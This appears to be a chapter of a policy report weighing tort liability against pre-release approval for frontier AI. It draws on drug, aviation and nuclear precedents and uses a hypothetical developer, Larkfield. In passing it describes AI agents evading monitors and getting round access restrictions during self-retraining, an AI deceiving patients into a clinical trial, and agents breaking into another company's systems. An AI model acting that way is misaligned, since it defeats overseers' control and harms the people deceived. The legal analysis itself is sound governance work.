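The economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation in two papers that journals published in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asks who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when a tree falls on a neighbour's garage, because the tree's owner knows the tree, can pay for the garage, and will certainly face a claim from the neighbour. Regulation works better for pollution that causes cancer decades later, because victims may never find out whom to sue.

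Frontier AI does not fit neatly on either side. Larkfield knows its own system better than any official does. But an authority that receives incident reports from every developer may know things that Larkfield doesn't, such as that agents at other companies have learned to fool the monitor it uses. The bigger problem is whether Larkfield could pay. A company weighing a precaution of cost $B$ counts only the harm it expects to pay for:

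$$B < (p_0-p_1)\,q\,\min(H,A)$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of the harm without the precaution, $p_1$ is the chance with it, $H$ is the size of the harm, $A$ is the most the company can lose, and $q$ is the chance that victims sue and win.

Suppose a better containment system for Larkfield's agents costs \$300 million and cuts the chance of a \$100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It saves society \$500 million in expectation, so Larkfield should buy it. But Larkfield can lose only \$20 billion. Even if victims are certain to sue and win, the system saves Larkfield only 0.5 per cent of \$20 billion, or \$100 million, so Larkfield does not buy it. Larkfield would buy it only if it had at least \$60 billion to lose, or \$80 billion if one claim in four failed.

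These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, buying the containment system could free Larkfield from liability altogether and save it the full 1 per cent of \$20 billion, or \$200 million. That saving comes closer to justifying the purchase but is still too small.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell analyses how to combine liability with regulation. In his numerical example, each firm could cause between \$10,000 and \$100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell which firms are the most dangerous. Under regulation alone, the best rule requires every firm to spend \$86.12 on care, which is too much for the safest firms and too little for the most dangerous. If firms can also be sued, and each has \$80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, the best required minimum falls to \$70, because most firms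 will spend more than that anyway to avoid damages. If each has only \$60,000 and a 50 per cent chance of facing a suit, liability adds nothing and the best minimum is again \$86.12.

Larkfield is in both situations, depending on the size of the accident. It can pay in full for one the size of Northgate's, so the authority can leave many of the precautions against such accidents to Larkfield and its lawyers. But it can pay for only a fifth of the \$100 billion disaster, so the authority has to rely mostly on the approval process to prevent that.

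### Getting Larkfield to spend the \$300 million

Compulsory insurance could give a developer more financial reason to prevent harm. If Larkfield had to carry \$60 billion of cover, the containment system would cut its insurer's expected payout by \$300 million. If the insurer could check that Larkfield used the system, it could lower the premium by the same amount, which would just cover the system's cost. With the \$50 million of cover that Munich Re sells, the premium would fall by only \$250,000.

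Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for frontier AI, wants the required insurance to increase with a system's dangerous capabilities and to cover training as well as deployment. Under the scheme in his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a developer could proceed only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, so the insurer would take the place of the approving authority. Insurers have good reason to judge the risk carefully because their own money is at stake, but they may refuse to cover a useful system merely because they cannot price the risk.

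A public authority can make the containment system a condition of approval, and then it doesn't matter how much Larkfield could lose. But the authority has to know how much the system reduces the risk. If the system cuts it only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the authority has ordered Larkfield to spend \$300 million to prevent \$100 million of expected harm. The authority also can't order a precaution that only Larkfield's engineers have thought of.

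Weil also proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the risk of disasters they could never pay for. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives patients into joining. The patients who fall ill can sue, and the deception is a warning that the system could cause worse harm.

Larkfield could not pay \$80 billion of the \$100 billion in harm from a disaster. The expected unpayable harm is therefore \$800 million without the containment system and \$400 million with it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, whether or not Larkfield buys the system. The punitive damages for a near miss would then be \$8 billion without the system and \$4 billion with it. Buying the system would save Larkfield \$400 million in expected punitive damages and \$100 million in expected ordinary damages. The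 total of \$500 million is exactly what the system saves society, so Larkfield would buy it.

The proposal fails if near misses are rare. If the chance of a near miss were 1 per cent, the award would have to be \$80 billion without the containment system or \$40 billion with it. Larkfield can pay only \$20 billion either way, so the system would save it nothing in punitive damages, and it would again refuse to buy the system. In this example, the chance of a near miss has to be at least 3 per cent for the proposal to work. Weil agrees that his framework would not work very well if developers expected few warnings.

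Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making the disaster any less likely. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* deals with this by giving each plaintiff a share

$$S = N\times\frac{C_P}{C_T}\times\frac{E_P}{E_A},$$

where $N$ is the expected unpayable harm, $C_P$ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and $C_T$ is all the ordinary damages that the developer could expect to cause. $E_P$ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of disaster, and $E_A$ is the average across all injuries. If halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of disaster, $E_P$ is 1. If it reduces the risk of disaster by only 10 per cent, $E_P$ is 0.2.

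Suppose half of Larkfield's expected ordinary damages come from agents that evade their monitors, with an $E_P$ of 1, and half from typing errors in invoices, with an $E_P$ of 0.2. Evasion would then account for about \$667 million of the \$800 million and typing errors for about \$133 million, so Larkfield would have far more reason to fix the evasion.

To help juries put a figure on harm too large for a company to pay for, Weil suggests that testers estimate whether a system could follow each route to disaster and whether it would. He also wants the estimate to reflect what a reasonable person would have known when the company decided to train or deploy the system. An approval process could make this proposal easier to apply, because the safety case would already contain dated estimates of the main risks.

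In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) still puts lawsuits first, rejecting the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until better regulation arrives. On the numbers above, he is right about accidents that companies can pay for and disasters that come with plenty of warnings, but his opponents have the better argument about disasters that may come without any. Weil has also acknowledged, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that a court could not sensibly hold a leading laboratory liable when its progress pushes rivals to take more risks.

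### Four links between approval and a lawsuit

A law that uses both tools has to tell courts what to do with an approval. It can choose among four links.

| Effect of approval | Ellery's negligence claim |
|---|---|
| None | The jury decides as if there had been no approval |
| Evidence of due care | The jury hears about the approval but can still find Larkfield careless |
| Presumption of due care | The court assumes that Larkfield was careful unless Ellery shows otherwise |
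| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim |

A safe harbour is a legal protection that a company earns by meeting stated conditions. It can be a presumption or an immunity.

American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care. *Myrick v. Mastagni*, a California appeal decided in 2010, shows how weak that evidence can be. A city had given owners of old brick buildings until 2018 to strengthen the buildings against earthquakes. One building collapsed in 2003 and killed two women, and its owners argued that they had no duty to act before the deadline. The court disagreed, because a regulation ordinarily sets a minimum and a reasonable owner might have to do more.

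A presumption can also give a developer little protection. Ellery already has to prove that Larkfield was careless, so if any evidence of carelessness overcomes the presumption, she needs only the evidence she would have brought anyway. The presumption would protect Larkfield substantially more if the law also demanded stronger proof, such as the clear and convincing evidence that the FRONTIER Act would require from people who sue its verifiers.

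Under strict liability, a developer is liable whether or not it was careful, so neither evidence nor a presumption of care helps it. Khanna's bill would reportedly combine licences with strict liability. Unless its text adds some protection, a licence would not reduce what Larkfield owed for an accident.

### Devices, drugs and reactors

Most injury claims rest on state law, which Congress can preempt, or displace, when it regulates a subject. One sentence in a federal approval statute could therefore end claims like Ellery's in every state.

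FDA approval of a balloon catheter blocked Charles Riegel's lawsuit against its maker, Medtronic. The catheter burst during an operation on his heart in 1996, after his doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Federal law bars states from imposing device requirements that differ from federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a damages award would be such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, but not on the ground that the approved design was bad.

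The Court stressed how thorough the review was. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. Most devices go through a quicker review, in which the maker shows that its product is much like one already on sale. That review took about 20 hours, and in 1996 the Court had let a patient sue over a device that had passed it.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an approved anti-nausea drug and some of it got into an artery. She said the label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection, and a jury awarded her about \$7 million. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had barred such claims for medical devices but not for drugs, and the drug's maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The maker would have avoided liability only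 with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. Two years later, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because the law required them to copy the brand-name label.

These cases suggest two tests for AI: how thoroughly the authority reviewed the product, and whether the developer could have made it safer without permission. Larkfield's approval might pass the first, but it would fail the second, because the company could have returned to the slower March version of its system on any day in June.

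The nuclear industry has a different bargain. Under the Price–Anderson Act, victims of a reactor accident can sue even though the government licensed the reactor. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator also gives up several defences and becomes in effect strictly liable. In return, the industry gets its \$16 billion cap on liability. (The declaration matters. The commission did not make one after Three Mile Island in 1979, and lawsuits over the accident went on for about two decades.)

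A cap of \$16 billion would make Larkfield even less willing to buy the containment system, which would then save it only \$80 million. The nuclear cap is tolerable because the commission can order precautions directly. Congress should not copy the cap for AI until an authority can order precautions from AI developers in the same way.

Federal control of safety does not necessarily rule out punitive damages. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not bar a \$10 million punitive award against the owner of a plutonium plant, after plutonium contaminated the apartment of Karen Silkwood, a plant employee. The ruling is encouraging for Weil's proposal, which would have to operate alongside any approval law.

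Congress can also override state regulation without touching damages claims. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute that Congress has not enacted, would suspend some state rules for AI developers for three years but keep ordinary injury law. This fits Dean Ball's preference for lawsuits over licences. A law that required approval would need to state equally clearly whether injury claims survive, or courts would spend years deciding whether approval blocks them, as it has for catheters, or allows them, as it has for drugs.

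### How California gave up on immunity

Successive versions of California's SB 813 used three of the four links in under eighteen months. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill began with close to full immunity. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would choose private certifiers, and nobody could collect damages for an injury caused by a certified model unless the defendant had intended the harm.

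The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis points out that users of certified systems would be better off not looking for dangers, because what they found might later help prove intent. It also notes that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

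Consumer lawyers opposed the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because terms such as "heightened care" were vague. A company cannot plan around a safe harbour if it does not know what it must do to qualify.

At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. Other companies that used the model lost their protection altogether. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it would have changed little for a plaintiff who already had to prove carelessness.

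By January 2026 the bill's listed provisions no longer included the protection. TechNet, a trade association, then complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint was reasonable because the scheme was voluntary, and a developer that invites auditors in takes on costs and embarrassment that its competitors can avoid.

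Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for expert verifiers by the start of 2028, but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that a qualifying audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

That wording covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result. If an auditor warned Larkfield about passwords left in files and Larkfield did nothing, Ellery could presumably use the audit against Larkfield. Courts should welcome such evidence, but while audits remain voluntary, it gives a developer who expects a bad result one more reason not to order one.

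### Senator Lummis's RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal safe harbour in her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which she introduced on 12 June 2025. The bill has not become law, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction.

Under the bill in the *Rise Act Text* from Senator Lummis's office, developers would be immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. A developer qualifies only if, before deployment, it publishes a model card, which describes the system and its limits, and a specification of how the system should behave. It must also keep both documents up to date.

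According to PYMNTS, Lummis says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" because it requires disclosure and leaves professionals responsible for their advice. That description is fair. The bill probably wouldn't cover the Northgate shutdown, since the system was repairing networks at night rather than helping a professional, such as a doctor, serve a patient or client.

But the condition is disclosure, which does not make a product safe. Suppose that Larkfield also sells a tool for reading brain scans and truthfully discloses in the model card that the tool misses one bleed in twenty. If a doctor relies on the tool and misses a bleed, the patient could sue the doctor but not Larkfield, even if Larkfield could have halved the error rate for very little money. Liability should fall at least partly on Larkfield, because it can retrain the model and the doctor cannot.

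### What protection gains and what it loses

The best argument for protection is that courts make mistakes. Suppose a reasonably safe Larkfield product would do \$1 billion of good, of which Larkfield would earn \$200 million. If there is a 3 per cent chance that a court will wrongly blame it for a \$10 billion accident, Larkfield's expected liability is \$300 million. That is more than it would earn, so it keeps the product off the market and society loses the benefit.

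The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer develop this argument for innovations that benefit society more than they benefit their makers. A regulator could find out in advance which firms are risky and set standards for them. A firm that met the standards should then be exempt from injury claims in some situations and face smaller penalties in others.

The argument for protecting approved developers from lawsuits depends on a regulator who can tell safe firms from dangerous ones. That may be realistic for software that reads medical scans, because testers can try it on thousands of past scans, but it isn't yet for self-improving systems, because nobody has agreed on what to measure. If approval rests on a weak test, protection gives developers of dangerous products the same certainty as developers of safe ones.

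Supporters also say that protection encourages companies to take part. This is a good argument for a voluntary scheme like SB 813, but it does not apply where approval is compulsory. If Larkfield cannot sell its system without approval, it already has a reason to seek it.

The main drawback of protection is that it weakens a developer's incentive to find and fix flaws after approval. Suppose that in April Larkfield's engineers find a flaw the reviewers missed, which has a 1 per cent chance of causing \$10 billion of harm and would cost \$40 million to fix. A liable company would pay \$40 million to avoid \$100 million in expected damages, but an immune company would save nothing by fixing the flaw. The authority could require developers to report and repair every flaw they find, but that would give an immune company a reason to stop looking for flaws.

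Lawsuits also bring out facts that regulators miss. The Supreme Court made this point in Levine's case, noting that the FDA had limited resources to monitor the thousands of drugs on the market. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows that a system that examines conduct only after harm, as courts do, can examine it in more detail for the same money because it has fewer cases to examine. If Larkfield's system changes every week, an authority has to check 52 versions a year, while a court has to study only the version that shut down the hospitals.

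Michigan tried something close to full immunity. From 1996, a state law protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from most injury claims unless they had bribed or deceived the FDA. The legislature repealed it in 2023, after Michigan patients had spent years unable to join lawsuits that people in other states could bring.

A narrower protection would keep most of the certainty with fewer drawbacks. If Larkfield told the authority about a particular risk, and the authority accepted it in a written decision with reasons, a court could presume that Larkfield was not careless to accept it too. If the authority never considered the risk, the approval would not protect Larkfield from claims about it. Developers would then have a reason to disclose what they know. The written decision is important because otherwise Larkfield could bury every imaginable risk in a long application and claim protection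 for all of them.

### After the approved system has changed itself

Even narrow protection assumes that the approved system caused the harm. In Ellery's case it didn't, because the authority approved the March version and Larkfield's agents retrained it in June.

The first version of SB 813 would have required each certifier to specify which updates needed a new certificate. Immunity would have depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. If the June retraining had fallen below the certifier's threshold for a new certificate, Ellery would have had no claim over a version that nobody outside Larkfield had examined. Certifiers who wanted Larkfield's business would also have had a reason to set the threshold high.

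Ending all protection at the first change would be simpler, but the developer of a system that changes every week would be protected for only one week. It would also discourage repairs, because a developer that found a dangerous flaw would lose its protection by fixing it. Drug law sensibly lets a maker that learns of a new danger strengthen its warning at once, while asking the FDA for approval. An AI law could let developers make urgent safety repairs on the same terms and keep their protection while the authority reviews the repairs.

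For other changes, protection could depend on a change control plan like those the FDA approves for medical software. Larkfield would stay protected for its small model that trains itself every night on mathematics exercises, as long as the model stayed within the plan. Larkfield should have to use complete logs to prove that it did, because Ellery has no way to prove that it didn't. Larkfield should lose the protection if the logs for the night in question are missing.

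This would not help Larkfield with a retraining as open-ended as the one in June. The agents were looking for faster ways to repair faults, and nobody had listed getting round a restriction as one of them. No reviewer had accepted that risk, so Larkfield should face the claim as if the new version had never been approved.

Some of the original approval could still count as evidence. If the authority had tested the switch that lets Northgate's staff stop the system, and the retraining had not affected the switch, the test would still help a jury decide whether the switch was good enough. The authority's finding that the March system respected access restrictions would be useless, because the retraining changed that behavior.

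Ball's draft suggests also asking the jury who had "material control" of the system, meaning both the technical ability and the legal right to direct or modify it. Larkfield could have stopped the automatic updates or restored the March version, so it probably had material control even though no employee chose the change. The answer might be different if Northgate had insisted on running the system on its own computers and locked Larkfield out.

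Weil's punitive damages would need a similar adjustment. He would measure the risk as it appeared when the company trained or deployed the system, and treat any modified version separately. But if a system retrains itself, perhaps nobody at Larkfield ever considered the risk of the new version. The law could instead measure the risk as it appeared when Larkfield decided to let its agents retrain a hospital system and send out the result without a human check. Larkfield could not have known then what the agents would change, but it knew that nobody would look at the change before the hospitals received it.

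## What does approval achieve and cost in other industries?

Supporters and opponents of approval for AI cite the same industries. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026) that review before release is "how we manage risk in aviation, in pharmaceuticals, in nuclear power". Dean Ball, whose draft statute favours lawsuits over licences, argued in a late 2025 debate, Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, that regimes like the FDA's "lock in all sorts of assumptions" that science later overturns.

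### Thalidomide

Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, but only 17 in the United States, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Ball that it had maimed over 100,000 American babies. The correct figure supports his case better, because it was low mainly thanks to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who refused to approve the drug for lack of safety data.

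Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market before US law required the FDA to approve new drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period each time. If a busier reviewer had missed the deadline, the company could have started selling the drug. In October 1962, Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval and to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

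The company had meanwhile given thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took it in what was effectively an unregulated trial. So a drug could do harm in the United States without going on sale there, just as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them. The 1962 law gave the FDA control over trials too, and an AI law would likewise need to cover testing and internal use.

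Approval might not have caught thalidomide without some luck. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would have let it through, because of the strain of rodent that testers would have used. Rats and mice tolerate thalidomide far better than rabbits or people do. The delay helped most, because reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe while Kelsey was asking for more data. A company can launch an AI model worldwide in a single day, so an AI authority could not count on such a warning unless it approved a limited release first.

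### The medicines that never arrived

The best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost comes from Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Sam Peltzman, an economist, assumed that drug companies want a certain number of drugs for a market of a given size, and close part of the gap each year:

$$n_t = a + b\,X_{t-2} + c\,P_{t-2} - k\,N_{t-1}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of new drugs in a year, $X$ measures prescription sales and $P$ spending on doctors (both around two years earlier), and $N$ is the number of drugs that companies have already developed. He fitted the equation to the years from 1948 to 1962, then used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. It predicted 41 a year, but they introduced about 16.

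Losing 25 drugs a year would matter little if they were useless, so Peltzman used the American Medical Association's reviews to compare drugs from before and after the law. Of 80 drugs from 1960–62, 16 were of doubtful value or had a better or cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of poor drugs halved, but the number of good ones also fell, from about 21 a year to 12, while the number of poor ones fell from about five to one. If the law caused the whole decline, it kept out roughly two good drugs for every poor one. Peltzman put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

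That "if" is the main weakness. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that drop, but he had only 15 years of data to fit it to. He also left drug safety to a separate study, although thalidomide was the reason the law passed. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, accept that he may have overstated the costs and understated the benefits. They describe a comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. Something besides the American law evidently contributed to the decline in both countries, though the law probably also discouraged British firms, many of which sold to Americans.

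Even half the effect Peltzman found would be serious. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while patients in Britain kept getting them. Someone who has a stroke that an unapproved drug would have prevented seldom learns that the drug existed, so a regulator hears far more about the bad products it approves than about the good ones it delays.

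### Faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Danzon and Keuffel report that the median approval time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months to 6.7 between 1993 and 2003.

The economist Mary Olson estimated that faster reviews led to 61 to 83 per cent more reports of fatal side effects from the drugs concerned. But she also estimated that these side effects offset only 8 per cent of the years of life that patients gained by getting new drugs sooner, or 11 per cent if doctors had failed to report many side effects. A study by Philipson and colleagues, cited in Mulligan (2022), also found large benefits and little loss of safety. So a good part of the old delay came from understaffing, and Congress shortened it without giving up approval. An AI authority should have fees and reviewers from the start.

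Olson's calculation does not apply to catastrophes, however. A bad drug hurts some of the people who take it, and the FDA can then withdraw it. Drugs are also easier to regulate than self-improving AI, because a molecule stays the same after approval and doctors know how to measure harms such as liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails its trials poses no threat on the shelf, whereas a rejected model is still worth stealing. Its developer can also keep using it.

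A drug company will need the FDA's approval again for its next product, so it has good reason not to deceive the agency about this one. That advantage carries over to AI, because frontier developers depend just as heavily on their next model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that control over market entry motivates companies in a way that fines do not, because rich technology firms budget for fines. The motive weakens once a product is on sale. For the new drugs the FDA approved in one year, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies five years later, according to Carpenter and Ezell. An AI authority should therefore make important follow-up tests a condition of keeping the permit.

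### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers need a type certificate, which approves a design and all its parts, and a production certificate, which lets them build copies of it. Ball notes that the FAA asks a maker for narrow proofs, such as that the turbine blades meet a technical standard, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Investigators add to those standards after each accident. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Certification is part of the reason, along with pilot training and air traffic control.

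The 737 MAX got through this system with a fatal flaw. The FAA certified it in 2017 as a variant of a plane from the 1960s, so reviewers concentrated on what Boeing said was new. One new feature was MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not find out. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

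Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that some of them had not passed on safety concerns, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, because it could never hire enough engineers to do everything itself, and flying had become steadily safer over that time. Delegation led to deaths when Boeing changed an important system and the people judging the plane still had the old description. Larkfield's June retraining of its network maintenance system followed the same pattern. Congress responded in 2020 by making manufacturers disclose changes to critical systems and giving the FAA more say over which employees could act for it. An AI authority that relied on company staff would need both powers.

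The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground planes. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 19 weeks after the first. Grounding a product is hard once airlines and passengers depend on it, which is an argument for requiring approval before launch.

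Still, aviation standards improve because engineers learn exactly what went wrong. Investigators traced both 737 MAX crashes to a faulty sensor reading and a particular piece of software, which Boeing could then rewrite. If AI agents had retrained a system 50 times since its last inspection, investigators might not be able to tell which change caused an accident.

### Nuclear reactors

American power companies traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, though since 1989 they have been able to get both at once. American reactors have an excellent safety record, and researchers have detected no deaths even from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But the reactors have been very expensive, and critics often blame licensing for this.

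They are partly right. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes to reactors that companies had already half built, which is about the most expensive time to make them. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million getting its first design certified. But a team led by Jessika Trancik at MIT found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. (Some of the supervision was itself there to satisfy inspectors, so the study doesn't clear the regulators entirely.)

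The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012. They were finished about seven years late and cost around $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. The wait for a licence can't explain these overruns, because they came after it. The builders had started before they finished the detailed design, and their main contractor went bankrupt. South Korea also licenses reactors, but it built the same few designs repeatedly, and its reported costs fell. Licensing seems to be affordable when the design and the rules both stay the same, but for self-improving AI both would change.

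Whatever its cause, the shortage of reactors did harm that a regulator looking only at reactor accidents would not count. Coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, against about 0.03 for nuclear power, according to Our World in Data. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause roughly 200 more deaths a year at that rate, although modern American coal plants are cleaner.

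### Why the Future of Life Institute wants approval

The institute's case rests partly on the risk of irreversible harm. When Ball said that a company whose AI killed people could face a lawsuit, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits work badly for the largest disasters. Tegmark accepts that society could learn from its mistakes with cars and fire, but thinks some technologies, such as hydrogen bombs, are too powerful for that. This reasoning supports approval in particular, because a power to halt systems may be used too late to prevent irreversible harm.

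Another reason to require approval is that companies know more about their products than anyone else, and even they may miss a danger, as the makers of thalidomide did. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) therefore recommends that independent auditors examine the most advanced systems, with the power to prohibit their release, and that developers be required to prove that a system is safe and brings a net public benefit. Auditors could uncover hidden facts without a veto, but the veto matters when the facts remain unclear after the audit.

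The institute also argues that competition leads companies to put safety second. A company that tests for three extra months may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage, and Tegmark expects it to reverse the incentive, since the first developer to meet the standard would get the market. That has happened in medicine, where companies spend heavily on trials because they cannot sell without them. But a compulsory waiting period would also bind every company, so competition is a clearer reason for a common rule than for approval in particular.

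### Why Dean Ball does not

Ball accepts that medicines need something like the FDA, but he thinks its history shows how rules become outdated. The FDA built its trials around average results in large groups of patients. Scientists now believe that one person's cancer may need a different treatment from another's. Such trials are poorly suited to testing individualized treatments, but the businesses that run them have an interest in keeping them. Standards for AI would become outdated even faster, and the firms and officials who had built their work around those standards would defend them.

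Ball also worries about who would use the power to approve models. Because AI affects almost every job, he expects threatened professions to ask an authority to block useful models. If only approved groups could do advanced research, they might form a cartel. In his worst case, a few people control the most powerful systems and most others have little say. This fear is broader than regulatory capture. A law could reduce the danger by limiting the authority to catastrophic risks, but Ball doubts that such a limit would survive democratic politics.

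The evidence on whether approval favors incumbents is mixed. Danzon and Keuffel note that much of the cost of regulation is the same whether a drug's market is small or large, so fewer drugs with small markets are worth developing. But they also report that some kinds of firm got faster reviews than others before 1992, and that this advantage disappeared after the FDA hired more reviewers. Thousands of small firms have entered the industry since the 1990s. In frontier AI, the price of chips already keeps most newcomers out. A subtler danger is that an approval authority might come to prefer a market with few companies because, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, approval is easier to run when there are only a few to watch.

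Instead of approval, Ball proposes transparency backed by ordinary injury law. Under the 2025 draft, a developer that had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, but nobody would have to approve the framework or the model. The framework would set out which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what would make it stop training or release, and how it handles risks from internal use. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that failed to comply.

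In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball added a proposal for private verifiers to check whether companies keep their word, much as auditors examine company accounts. He estimates that financial audits cost less than 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue on average. He still opposed binding safety standards for automated research at that stage, because he doubted that officials could write good ones. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Approval would restrain the company, but he held these views before he joined.

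Ball's plan would be cheap and quick to adapt, and it covers internal use, which a release permit would miss. Its weakness is that each company writes its own limits. If Larkfield published a framework that let its agents redesign their successors without supervision, and then did that, a verifier would have to report that Larkfield had complied. For the disasters that lawsuits cannot handle, Ball would guard physical bottlenecks, for example by making companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. Screening could stop a terrorist who has asked a model for a virus, but it would do little about a system that improves itself inside its developer's data centre, where the bottleneck is the supply of chips.

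Some opponents of approval also object to what the federal government does now. Ball called the White House's pressure on Anthropic over its Mythos model "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In July 2026 the Cato Institute wrote that the government's informal reviews were in some ways worse than formal licensing, since companies had no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Cato wants Congress to write a narrow law instead.

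### When would a review be worth its cost?

Imagine that Larkfield's new model would bring its users $20 billion of benefits a year. A 90-day review postpones about $5 billion of that. Call this cost $C$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster costing $H$, and $q$ the share of such models that the review would catch. The review pays when

$$p\,q\,H > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{qH}.$$

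If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the review catches half of the dangerous models, the review is worth its cost when the chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause such a disaster exceeds 1 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Review pays if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1% |
| Review costs $500 million | 0.1% |
| Review costs $50 billion | 10% |
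| Disaster costs $100 billion | 10% |
| Disaster costs $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| Review catches 90% of dangerous models | 0.6% |
| Review catches 10% | 5% |
| Review also blocks one safe model in ten, losing $50 billion each time | 2% |

The share caught should include only models that nobody would otherwise have stopped. If a halting power would stop 40 per cent of dangerous models in time and approval would stop 50 per cent, approval adds only 10 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Frequent updates also raise the threshold. If Larkfield needed twelve such reviews a year, the chance of a disaster over the year would have to exceed 12 per cent to justify them, which is a good reason to let minor changes go ahead under a plan approved in advance.

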